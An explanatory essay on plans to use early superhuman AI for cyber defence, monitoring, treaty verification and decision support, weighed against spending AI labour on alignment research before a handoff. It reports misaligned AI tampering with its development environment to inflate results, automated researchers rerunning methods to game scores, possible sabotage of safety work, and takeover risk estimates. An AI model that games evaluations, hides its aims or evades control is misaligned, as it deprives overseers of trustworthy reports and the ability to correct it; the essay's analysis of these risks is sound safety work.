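# Using Early Superhuman AI to Buy Time: Defence, Monitoring, Verification and Decision-Making

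## What it means to buy time with early superhuman AI

In AI safety, buying time means lengthening the period in which people can still notice and correct mistakes with advanced AI, before one becomes permanent. Laws, treaties and company policies can do this. One family of proposals would give part of the work to the first AI systems that outperform human experts. Developers and governments would use these systems to repair software, watch for dangerous activity, check that countries keep their agreements, and help institutions decide and negotiate.

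Early superhuman AI beats the best human experts at many important tasks but cannot yet overpower human institutions, given the precautions in place. Whether a system could overpower them depends partly on precautions such as how well its operators have secured their computers and how closely they check its work. In *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls much the same range of capability a "sweet spot". The safe window is the period in which such systems can do valuable work and humans can still correct or stop them. Better precautions lengthen this window, and AI labour can help to build them. The window may also open earlier for some jobs than for others. Carlsmith suggests, for example, that helping parties to coordinate might take less capability than doing safety research. He is not sure that the world will get to use such a window, and he is less sure that it would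 last.

### Why a careful developer cannot just wait

A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. This is a worry because developers train these systems largely by rewarding behaviour that looks good to a supervisor. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, gives the example of a system that writes a program which seems to work but also tampers with the development environment to make its results look better than they are. If the supervisor misses the tampering and rewards the program, the system learns to do it again. Penalising bad behaviour whenever it is found may not help much, because on Karnofsky's account this could produce a system that behaves well only while humans can stop it.

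Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Nobody knows how long it will take. AI systems already help build their successors and may eventually do most of that work, a stage called the automation of AI research. AI could then become more capable much faster than people learn to make it safe.

A developer that sees this coming can hold off. Its rivals may not.

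### Karnofsky's fictional developer

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked through this dilemma in a series of 2022 essays, using an invented company called Magma. Magma's leaders have good reason to think that within a year they can build transformative AI, which roughly means AI that could dramatically speed up science and technology. They have between six months and two years to take special precautions before there is much chance of anyone else deploying something similar.

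If Magma uses its system, even for something as benign as curing cancer, the system may be misaligned and find a way to take control. Karnofsky calls this action risk. If Magma doesn't use it, someone else may build the same thing with less care, which he calls inaction risk. He proposes that Magma's main goal should be to lower the odds that less cautious developers cause a catastrophe, while avoiding causing one itself.

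Safe and powerful systems could serve that goal in several ways. Karnofsky labels the one closest to buying time "defense/deterrence/hardening". Aligned systems would find and patch security holes that misaligned ones might otherwise exploit. Magma would build tools that companies and governments could use to watch for dangerous actions, whether by misaligned AI or by people with AI help. A misaligned system would have to compete with aligned ones to earn money or gain influence, which might deter it from trying. Karnofsky also lists doing alignment research, helping companies and governments coordinate, enforcing regulation, and giving advice.

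He says the defensive part requires Magma's safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, to be at least as powerful in aggregate as the less safe systems that others might deploy. Those other systems keep improving, so defence lowers inaction risk only for a while. Magma uses that time to build systems that are more advanced and still safe, then repeats the process, possibly many times.

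Karnofsky was open about the scenario's many assumptions. He called it a nearcast because it supposes that transformative AI arrives very soon, in a world otherwise much like that of 2022. He assumed that the most direct training route would lead to systems that try to overpower humanity, and that people would find this hard to detect. For convenience, the scenario follows one leading developer, Magma. Karnofsky gave Magma good intentions and a trusting relationship with an imaginary international agency that tracks AI projects and acts against dangerous ones, and he acknowledged that this was optimistic.

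The most important assumption for buying time is that Magma has a substantial lead. Magma can delay because nobody is close behind. If its lead were only a few weeks, the company would have hardly any time for its own precautions, let alone for patching other people's software.

Proposals also differ on when defensive deployment should begin. Karnofsky's companion essay, *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis* (2022), places it in a second phase, which starts only when Magma has a system that is both highly powerful and reliably aligned. Until then, the company focuses on alignment, protecting its models from theft, and making deals with other companies to reduce the pressure to race. Carlsmith would start sooner, without waiting for human researchers to make a radical advance in alignment. Plans like his use systems whose alignment may still be uncertain and rely on precautions to limit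 the damage if those systems turn out to be misaligned. This is riskier than Karnofsky's proposal but requires less progress before the work can begin.

Real companies now face a version of Magma's problem. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Anthropic was speeding up its own AI development at the time, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

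### Three kinds of delay

People use "buying time" to mean at least three things: delaying a dangerous capability, delaying its spread, and reducing the harm it does once it has spread. Evidence that one of these works doesn't show that the others do.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) traces harm from AI along a chain in which someone develops a capability, it reaches various users, one of them uses it dangerously, and an initial harm follows, then a wider impact. Its running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends deceptive messages to chosen targets, here a company's staff, to get sensitive information. A general-purpose AI model could automate writing these messages.

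Delaying the capability means acting before anyone has developed it. In the phishing case, developers would refrain from building models with that capability. If this works, it delays every later step in the chain, and it is the only one of the three approaches that also delays the arrival of a dangerously misaligned system. But every developer near the frontier has to hold back, because the delay ends as soon as one of them develops the capability.

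Delaying the spread means that one or a few developers have the capability and most of the world does not. The developer of the phishing-capable model might offer it only through its own servers and cut off customers who use it for fraud. Such limits can fail. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's Llama model appeared online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers on request. The limits also become less effective over time, because the cost of reproducing a given capability keeps falling. For this reason, the policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes tracking the most advanced systems from restricting a fixed level of capability. Governments can track the most advanced systems, which need enormous computing clusters. Restricting a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid, gets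 harder every year as more people can afford to reproduce it.

Reducing the harm means accepting that the capability is already available and making it less damaging. The company in the example trains its staff to recognise deceptive messages and restricts its most sensitive files to a few people, who need a colleague's approval to open them. Bernardi and colleagues call such measures adaptation, which in their usage includes both making dangerous use harder and limiting its consequences. Adaptation postpones the day when a given capability could cause a catastrophe, perhaps indefinitely. It doesn't delay any AI system, but for someone worried about that catastrophe the effect is much the same.

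Toner calls the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability the "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She sees two ways to lengthen it. Developers and governments can delay wide availability, for instance by keeping new models private for a while. Forecasters can also give clear warning earlier, so that preparation starts sooner without holding back any models. Toner thought that the warning for models able to help novices make known pathogens had already come, and that work on countermeasures should therefore start at once. The buffer only helps if defenders use it, and much of the work she has in mind, such as stockpiling protective equipment, needs no AI.

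She is much less hopeful, however, that adaptation would help against an AI takeover. Societies have long experience of criminals using new tools, she argues, but none of machines more capable than themselves. Karnofsky meant his hardening measures specifically to guard against such a takeover. Both may be right about different systems, since patched software could stop a misaligned AI roughly as strong as the defenders but do little against one far stronger.

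### The four tasks

Protective work covers tasks that reduce or delay danger rather than make AI more capable. Alignment research also reduces danger, but it needs a separate name because it works on the AI systems themselves and competes with protective work for the same AI labour. Four protective tasks come up repeatedly.

Cyber defence means using AI to find and repair software flaws before human or AI attackers exploit them. This mostly reduces harm after a capability has spread. It also delays the spread when the software protects a developer's models, because anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, has the model.

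Monitoring means using AI to look for signs of dangerous activity by misaligned systems or by people. It reduces harm directly, because defenders can contain an attack they notice early. It may also produce evidence that persuades companies or governments to hold back the next capability.

Verification means checking that a party to an agreement does what it promised, without relying on its word. AI could help design monitoring devices built into computer chips, or inspections that expose risky activity while keeping trade secrets private. The aim is to delay the dangerous capability itself. Rivals need verification for this because they are unlikely to both hold back for long if neither can tell whether the other is cheating.

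Decision support covers forecasts, advice and help with negotiation. It does not delay anything by itself, but better-informed institutions might act sooner and reach agreements they would otherwise have missed, most importantly agreements to hold back a capability that nobody can yet make safe.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

The most detailed outside evidence on the pace of progress is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed an eleven-week investigation at the company by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Since October 2025, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, and METR attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI, though human researchers remained in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Lorica (2026),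 in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that this figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Progress is uneven, however. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's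 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that AI completes far shorter tasks in messy real work than the benchmark trends imply. If that pattern holds, the safe window will open at different times for the four tasks, much earlier for software repair, where a test can often confirm the result, than for advice to a government, where proof may take years.

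## The case for putting AI labour into protective work

People who want AI to do protective work worry that AI capabilities will advance faster than safety work. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* describes two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, each generation of AI helps developers build a better one. In the safety loop, people use the AI systems they can work with safely to get better at handling the next ones. Carlsmith is most scared of scenarios in which the capabilities loop takes off while safety work still depends on scarce, slow human researchers. In those scenarios, the researchers won't finish in time unless the job turns out to be small or developers hold back.

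He proposes speeding up the safety loop too, by giving AI systems as much safety work as they can safely do. He cares most about alignment research, but he also wants AI labour to strengthen the outside world's defences, judge risks and make it easier for developers to slow down.

### Carlsmith's three security factors

*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) sets out a simple model of what this labour should improve. Each developer has a capability frontier, meaning the most powerful AI systems it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Success depends mainly on three "security factors", which are safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint.

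Safety progress extends the safety range. Alignment research does this by making a system's motives more reliable. Developers can also limit what a system can do, or give it reasons to cooperate. Carlsmith also counts hardening the wider world as safety progress, because a system that would be dangerous in a world full of vulnerable software may be safe to run once people have fixed that software.

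Risk evaluation means working out where the frontier and the safety range lie, and where the next step in development would put them. It includes forecasts, tests for dangerous capabilities, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

Capability restraint means slowing or steering development so that the frontier stays inside the range. A single company may do this by being cautious, several may make commitments that each can verify, or a government may enforce rules on all of them.

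Carlsmith compares the problem to exploring a dark cave with patches of slime that release poison gas if touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely (safety progress) and a weak flashlight for spotting it (risk evaluation), and they can stand still until they have cleared the way (capability restraint). A better lamp does little for explorers who can't see the slime or won't stop walking, which is a good reason to put AI labour into all three. An AI system in the "sweet spot" can greatly improve all three while still being safe to use.

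Other developers are also building advanced AI, and some may be reckless. Karnofsky's Magma faced the same problem. Much protective work helps with this because it benefits others as well as the developer that pays for it. If one company's AI repairs a widely used program, the repair also protects against attacks by other companies' models.

Carlsmith adds a catch-all factor, "backdrop capacity", for how well a society functions in general, including the quality of its institutions and public discussion and how well its people resolve conflicts. AI advice to governments would mostly improve backdrop capacity, and affect the three main factors indirectly.

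### What the AI systems would work on

Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt give a fuller list of jobs in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Existential security means safety from catastrophes that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt sort the most promising tools into three groups.

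Epistemic tools help people anticipate what will happen and work out how to respond. They include AI forecasters, fact-checkers that also rate how truthful other AI systems are, and systems that help with hard moral questions. A forecaster with a strong track record could give rivals who distrust each other shared expectations.

Coordination tools help groups reach outcomes that all of them would prefer but that their separate incentives prevent. An AI negotiator could search a huge number of possible agreements, using confidential information from each side without revealing it to the others. An AI arms inspector could report violations without leaking the secrets it saw. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that a small group might use these tools to take and keep power. They also warn that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to make credible threats, or commit humanity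 to something before it knows enough to choose well.

Risk-targeted tools each address a specific danger. AI could strengthen information security so that thieves cannot steal powerful models, or screen for people trying to make pandemic viruses. This category also includes automated alignment research, so it is broader than protective work.

Ajeya Cotra, a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), named much the same jobs in an interview that 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity, recorded in October 2025 and published in February 2026. She would put AI labour into alignment, cyber defence, biological defence, and a broad category of work that helps people find the truth and reach compromises. In biological defence, she would use it to detect new pathogens, develop treatments and manufacture protective equipment much faster than people can today.

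Cotra argues that people have often used a technology to solve problems it created, odd as that may sound. Cars gave criminals new ways to commit crimes, but the police got cars too. She thinks people tend to imagine the harm from a new technology in more detail than the responses it makes possible. But she says AI may leave much less time for those responses than cars did.

One advantage of several of these jobs is that people can check the results. Parts of alignment research are hard to check. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that even AI systems with no intention of sabotage could produce convincing but disastrously wrong safety assessments, because many of the tasks lack clear standards and human judgement is systematically flawed on them. Carlsmith is less worried about forecasting, cyber security and on-chip monitoring devices. People can eventually compare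 a forecast with events, and they can test a software repair. He thinks misaligned systems could also try to sabotage protective work, but would find it harder to get away with this where people can check the work properly. He is more wary of military AI that enforces limits on other countries' AI development, because it could give a misaligned system unusually dangerous options.

### Why the timing matters

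Cotra's argument is mostly about the period after AI automates AI research, when ten to thirty years of progress might take a year or two, or even six months. At the start of this period, the systems may not be very dangerous, but they would be numerous and extremely good at research. By the end, they may be beyond anyone's control. Cotra thinks this change could take about 12 months by default.

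She thinks society should spend those months moving as much AI labour as it can from AI research to protection against the next generations of AI. Each generation would help people control and align the one after it. She thinks people should use AI for protective work as soon as it is any good at it, rather than wait for this moment, but she expects a lot of jobs to become much easier to automate then, when little time is left.

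The plan depends on a period between useful and vastly superhuman AI that people can see coming and that lasts at least six months or so without drastic measures. If the transition took only days or weeks, nobody would have time to redirect AI labour, and people might not notice until it was too late. METR's findings at Anthropic fit gradual progress better than a sudden jump, though they can't rule out a jump later.

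To help people notice in time, Cotra wants companies to report their best internal test scores every three months, whether or not they have released a new product. She would also like to know what fraction of a company's code changes are both written and reviewed by AI systems, with little human involvement. Requiring human approval for everything limits how fast progress can go, so a sharp rise in this fraction would be an important warning.

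Philanthropic funders could also supply some of this labour. Cotra says more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money goes on human salaries, but within a few years most of the grant money might be better spent on AI systems doing similar work. A foundation with billions of dollars ready could then pay for a great deal of protective work quickly, provided developers were still selling access to good enough models at a price it could afford.

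### What to do during a pause

Cotra thinks twelve months is too short for the transition. Given a clear warning that it was about to begin, she would vote to make it last at least ten times as long. An obvious alternative to her plan is therefore to stop AI development as soon as the warning comes and do the protective work without rushing.

Cotra says the two are compatible, and hopes that the world would pause. But she thinks of a pause as a matter of degree. By default, almost 100% of AI labour might go into making better AI, more AI and more chips. In a complete stop, the share would be 0%. Governments and developers could choose any share in between, and change it several times as they learned more.

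The share of AI labour diverted is an imperfect measure of how much a partial pause slows AI progress. If total AI labour doubles, a developer that diverts half of it still puts as much into AI progress as before. A partial pause would have to divert an ever larger share to hold that effort constant as AI labour grows.

Cotra also argues that the purpose of a pause is to do protective work, such as patching software and producing vaccines. People would still have to do this work in the time a pause gave them, and they could use the AI systems that already existed to help.

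Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that even if AI systems do all of the alignment work, it still matters how long they have to do it. He wrote the essay in 2026 while working at Anthropic, though he was speaking for himself. He prefers restraint that continues at every new level of capability, with a safety standard that developers must meet before they go further. He would not rely on a single pause, because the race might resume unchanged afterwards. Cotra likewise would rather see capabilities rise slowly than halt for ten years and then jump.

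Protective work can also reduce the harm done by waiting. During each year of delay, people die whom safe superintelligence might have saved, and humanity remains exposed to dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. In a rough calculation, Carlsmith uses a 0.75% yearly risk of death for the average person and a 0.1% yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. He concludes that another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Better biological defences would lower the reduction needed to justify delay, but it would rise if AI made pandemics easier to cause and defences fell behind.

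AI labour may be less useful for bringing about a pause. It could help with negotiating and monitoring one, but Carlsmith notes that if governments could already agree to a global pause and mainly lack the political will, it isn't clear how much additional AI labour would help.

Thinking about pauses in this way leads Cotra to the more controversial conclusion that it might often be worth advancing AI capabilities a little further, especially in a chosen direction. This could produce systems that are much better at biological defence but still controllable.

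### Carlsmith's replies to practical objections

Any developer that wanted to keep going could make the same argument. Carlsmith considers this among six practical objections to using AI labour for safety. He accepts that people might use the idea as cover for dangerous development, but replies that this doesn't affect whether the plan would work. If it would, he thinks people should say so and look for other ways to limit the abuse. His reply is fair, but he doesn't suggest what those ways might be.

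A related objection is that the effort would speed up AI in general. Carlsmith replies that people can focus on using AI labour well once it exists, without making it arrive sooner. He also favours deliberately speeding up some safety applications, mainly those that overlap little with general AI progress. He adds that companies already spend so much on frontier AI that safety projects are unlikely to change its pace much.

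He largely concedes that the plan could make people complacent. Those who expect AI to solve the problem may neglect the work that humans have to do first, so he wants specific plans for handing over each job. He also concedes that people could start too early and spend months on something that a slightly better model would soon do with far less effort, but he gives no rule for when to begin.

Delegation could also do harm even if the AI systems behave broadly as intended. People might come to depend on them, understand less of what is going on, and find it harder to stay in control later. Carlsmith is somewhat worried about this, but thinks the safety benefits would probably outweigh this risk.

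His least convincing reply is to the objection that this distracts from restraining AI development by ordinary political means. He says that AI labour for safety deserves at least a substantial share of the effort, and is therefore not a distraction. Someone who thinks restraint should come first would reject that first claim, and he doesn't argue for it there.

### Getting the useful tools first

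Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt favour speeding up chosen tools, but they expect the gains to be limited. They argue that companies will build most valuable applications fairly soon after they become possible, so a dedicated effort won't bring one forward by decades. The gain may be a few weeks or months for popular applications, and could be many months or even years for those that few customers want or that something other than AI is holding up.

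They argue that even small gains could matter a great deal. Suppose a model that can design a dangerous virus will appear in June, and a good system for screening synthetic DNA orders will be ready in August. Bringing the screening system forward by three months would put it in place in May, before the model appears. When AI is progressing quickly, many capabilities arrive close together, so a shift of a few months is more likely to change their order.

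This argument is weaker where attackers and defenders need the same skill. A model that can find flaws in software can help either side, so selective training cannot make the defensive skill arrive first. Defenders would need to get the model before attackers do, or put it to use faster.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest several ways to bring a tool into use sooner. People can collect specialised training data, design tests of good performance, and improve the scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it carry out a task. They can also persuade AI companies and governments to set aside computing power for the tool, or work on obstacles that have little to do with AI, such as an awkward interface or a lack of trust among users. One advantage is that a single team can often do this work alone, whereas delaying a dangerous application is more likely to need wide agreement. The two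 researchers think that perhaps 30% of people working to reduce existential risk should already be focusing on such tools.

### If AI is good at the wrong things

The plan could still fail if the useful skills come too late. Cotra describes an extreme case in which AI systems are brilliant at AI research but bad at everything else, including safety research that looks very similar. They might only be able to make later models learn from less data. Rob Wiblin, her interviewer, objected that such a narrow system would not be very threatening. Cotra replied that the threat would come at the end, because the narrow systems might stumble on a method that quickly produces a general superintelligence, after months in which everyone knew what was happening but had no AI that could help.

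A milder version of this problem already exists. Cotra says current systems are far more useful to her friends who do machine-learning research than to her when she makes grant decisions or thinks about strategy. Some of those friends work on safety, so that kind of safety research should get help early. But she expects AI to be worse at jobs that are less like software engineering, and says areas such as policy design, negotiation and moral philosophy may lag behind.

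A large part of the reason is that some skills are easier to get feedback on than others. Developers can train a model to program by checking whether its code runs, and they can train one to write proposals that a reader finds convincing. It is much harder to train a model to carry out a proposal over a year, managing thousands of people and robots. Wiblin imagined an AI that designs an excellent defence against biological weapons and tells people to make ten billion units, but is no good at manufacturing.

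Cotra replies that AI at this stage will by definition be very good at AI research, so people could use it to develop the missing skills, such as biological defence or moral philosophy, and the extra effort would be well worth making by then. This reply is strong if the skills are missing because nobody has tried hard enough to develop them, but weaker if the reason is that success takes years to recognise. Even an AI that is excellent at research would need some way to tell good advice to a government from bad. This is a reason to start early on the data and tests that Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend, such as collections of known mistakes in decision-making and benchmarks for negotiation tools.

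Some work, such as building factories, will be slow however capable the AI systems are. A hundred copies of a model can look for an idea at the same time, but if a problem needs four insights that build on one another, the copies still have to find them in order. AI might draft an agreement between the United States and China in minutes, but officials from both countries would still have to meet, argue about it and ratify it.

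Cotra therefore advises people to start now on the jobs that AI will be least able to speed up later. Her main example is physical infrastructure, including stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment. She would also start spreading the idea of a treaty under which countries slow AI down and use much of their computing power for protective work, because she thinks it takes years before governments will seriously consider an idea like that. She also wants governments to remove the red tape that keeps them from using AI, so that regulators don't fall far behind the companies they oversee.

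## The case for spending AI labour on alignment research first

Cotra's list of jobs for AI includes alignment research as well as cyber and biological defence. A developer whose rivals are only a few months behind may not have time to do all of them well. Some researchers think the developer should spend most of those months making the next generation of AI trustworthy, because protective work only postpones a problem that alignment research could remove.

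Defenders have to start again whenever somebody builds a much more capable AI. Alignment research could end this cycle by producing AI systems that people can trust to build their own successors. Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen describe this goal in a rough draft roadmap for AI developers, which another writer condensed in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*. They plan for a "handoff", in which AI systems take over strategic decisions and nearly all the work of developing AI. The first systems to do this should be aligned, wise and competent enough to make each later generation better in all three respects. People might not be able to reverse a handoff to the wrong systems.

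### Clymer's three end states

Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, published in 2025 on the blog of the nonprofit Redwood Research, is a plan for a responsible AI developer. It has three acceptable end states. In the first, the developer makes its human researchers obsolete by building AI systems that do safety research better than they do and are trustworthy enough to take it over. In the second, developers and governments coordinate a long pause. In the third, the developer gives up its position and lets others overtake it.

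The developer can work towards the first mostly by itself. A coordinated pause needs other companies and governments, so AI that helps with verification or negotiation would be more useful there.

Greenblatt and Larsen take seriously an option similar to giving up the lead, in which the company stops improving its AI, puts all its resources into safety research and passes the results to whoever overtakes it. This would also show governments that the company believes its own warnings about the danger. The research might be wasted if competitors were unable or unwilling to use it, though Greenblatt and Larsen warn that this is a convenient thing for a company to believe. They think chief executives would probably refuse to take this option.

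Clymer proposes that, until AI makes AI research much faster, the developer put most of its safety resources into raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to obtain safety research from AI systems, and preparing extreme security. Even this plan therefore starts one kind of protective work, security, early, because a developer whose model is stolen loses the lead that would have given it time for alignment research. Raising awareness also has to start early, since governments that first hear of the danger in the final months are unlikely to agree to a long pause.

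### How much time each plan assumes

The time a developer has for safety work depends largely on who else is willing to act. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts the possibilities by political will. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work while AI advances slowly. Under Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. Under Plan C, the leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months, which it is willing to use to reduce misalignment risk. Under Plan D, there is almost no lead, and a small team inside the company with some computing power tries to get as much safety research as it can from the AI systems before a handoff.

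Greenblatt estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under a fifth plan, E, in which hardly anyone makes a dedicated effort and the priority is to create political will. He advises people to concentrate on Plans C and D. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recommends its own "Plan A" in *AI 2040*. According to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), the group gives that plan only a 3 to 15% chance of happening and considers Plan D the most likely, at 25 to 50%.

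Protective work looks much more worthwhile with ten years than with six months. Over ten years, governments can replace old software, build factories for protective equipment and negotiate inspections. AI may also stay near human level for much of that time, so defences built early would remain useful. One to three years is enough for some of this work, particularly if a government pushes for it. With only six months, most of these projects would barely have started by the time the company had to hand over to far more capable systems or lose its lead. This is why Greenblatt and Larsen consider hardening the outside world less important under Plan C than under Plans A or B, though they would still use AI for the easiest improvements.

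Under Plan D, a small team has little AI labour to spare and no authority to launch a national defence programme. *Ten people on the inside*, an essay about a company in a similar position, argues that political will this weak is fairly likely if advanced AI arrives soon. It warns that too much safety planning assumes a responsible developer with a substantial lead.

The roadmap treats lengthening the lead differently from hardening the world. Safety research comes first, but buying time becomes a high priority once AI is very useful for it. Greenblatt and Larsen would have AI improve verification, help governments stop dangerous models from spreading, and demonstrate risks to make others more willing to slow down. They also include weapons research, although they call it obviously dangerous.

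Greenblatt and Larsen date the start of the critical period roughly to when AI triples the effective labour going into AI research. They think AI may not be very useful for much of the military, cyber and surveillance work until well after that. By the time its AI is very useful for this work, a company with a short lead could have little time left to use it.

### When to spend the lead

The roadmap covers a Plan C company with a lead of one to twelve months. By default, the company would keep improving its AI systems until they could automate both AI research and safety research, even if they were not yet trustworthy. It would then stop and use most of its lead to make them trustworthy. It would save the rest so that the AI systems in charge after the handoff had time to proceed safely.

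The argument for stopping this late is that better AI systems get more safety research done in each month of delay, and that researchers can study the systems they will have to trust. But until it stops, the company has to run increasingly dangerous systems and rely on its precautions. Greenblatt and Larsen accept some risk of losing control during this stage in exchange for a longer period of work before the handoff.

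The plan makes the best of limited resources, but its proponents say that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably its most likely outcome. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a strong reason to look for more time, even if they agree that alignment research is the best use of the time the company already has.

### Comparing the returns

Much of alignment research is designing training methods, writing code and running experiments, and AI is already strongest at this kind of machine-learning work. The developer also has the models, the computers and many of the researchers it needs. Protective work more often depends on people outside the developer. Users have to install a software patch before it protects them, and countries have to accept a device for verifying a treaty before it is useful.

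AI will probably speed up safety research less than it speeds up AI research in general, because safety work is harder to check and people are more confused about what to do. In one of his estimates, Greenblatt raises the general speed-up to the power of 0.6 to get the speed-up for safety research. A general speed-up of 3 then gives a safety speed-up of 1.9, and a general speed-up of 15 gives about 5. He expects safety research to go about 3 times faster on average over that range. At that rate, a company with a six-month lead could do as much safety research as 18 months at the old pace would produce, and it wouldn't need anyone else's agreement.

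Diverting some of the labour can still be worthwhile. Suppose a company has a six-month lead and moves a fifth of its AI safety labour from alignment research to buying time. If research output is proportional to labour, the company completes as much alignment research as before if its lead grows by a month and a half. With a three-year lead, the same diversion would have to add nine months. A company with a short lead therefore needs to gain less time, but has to gain it much sooner. Six months is probably too little to negotiate a treaty, but it may be enough to show a rival convincing evidence of danger and persuade it to wait.

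### How well AI does alignment research

The best recent evidence on these returns comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 report by Chen, Wen and Kirchner on work they did in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They chose ten known failures that already had good tests. These included deception, leaking private information, and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, they picked a small, openly available model that was prone to it.

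Five AI researchers, each running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on each failure in parallel. Each one read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A separate AI monitor checked the code and rejected, among others, methods that copied a stronger model's behaviour or trained on the test material. If the monitor approved, the AI researcher trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and all five researchers could see the scores and build on one another's methods. This continued until the scores stopped improving, for a maximum of 48 hours.

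The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the training closed:

(score after training − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60% to 90% on a test would close three quarters of the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests for each failure using a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it left any test unimproved.

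Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untrained model on a test the automated researchers had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures and gave them up to eight hours. The AI researchers' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the AI researchers from a human idea did not help them. The AI researchers cost about $4 an hour to run, while the humans received $150 an hour.

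But this comparison overstates the AI's advantage. The humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the AI figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so includes some luck. The advantage also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. On deception, the AI researchers closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals 20%, but Anthropic says the best AI method did only 20% better than the best human one.

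A smaller experiment came closer to what alignment-first plans require, which is that a weaker system help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the somewhat stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for Anthropic's full alignment training. The winning data set had only about 2,400 examples. But the 65% comes from the same automated audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to do well on, and the early version had already received some alignment-related training.

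The chosen methods had to pass a check for damage to the model's other abilities, but the check was too loose to catch moderate losses. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, although each drop was within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive heavy further training for other tasks. A monitor also found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of these, an AI researcher had rerun the same method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods that the report relies on came from cheating.

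The experiment shows that AI can already do useful alignment research cheaply when there is a good test for measuring progress. It provides much less evidence about failures that nobody knows how to measure, which matter more for a handoff. A company could greatly reduce sycophancy and still not know whether its AI was hiding its aims.

### Why alignment may need time more than labour

Greenblatt and Larsen say the rest of the work is hard to check, because current AI is quite good at producing bad philosophy that looks valid, and some of the reasoning a handoff depends on is close to philosophy. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gave the same reason for expecting convincing but wrong safety assessments. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* says Google's plan to use AI for alignment research works only if the AI helpers are aligned, people can easily tell when they are not,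 or their misalignment somehow doesn't matter.

More AI labour does little about this if people can't keep up with the results. Greenblatt and Larsen expect human understanding to limit the research by the time the company stops to prepare for a handoff. They argue that even smarter AI systems wouldn't speed it up, because people would have to hold them back while checking their work. If Greenblatt and Larsen are right, the calculation above overstates what a company loses by diverting labour. The last fifth of its AI researchers might add almost nothing to alignment, while another two months would let its human researchers read and test more of the work they already had.

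Some experiments also take time however many AI researchers there are. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. They warn that more serious failures may appear only when an AI system works on its own for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to see them reliably. Anthropic has described a procedure in which developers audit a model during training and, if they find signs of misalignment, go back to an earlier version and try again with what they have learned. A few extra months would allow more of these attempts. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, he thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months, and he doesn't expect the world to solve it in time.

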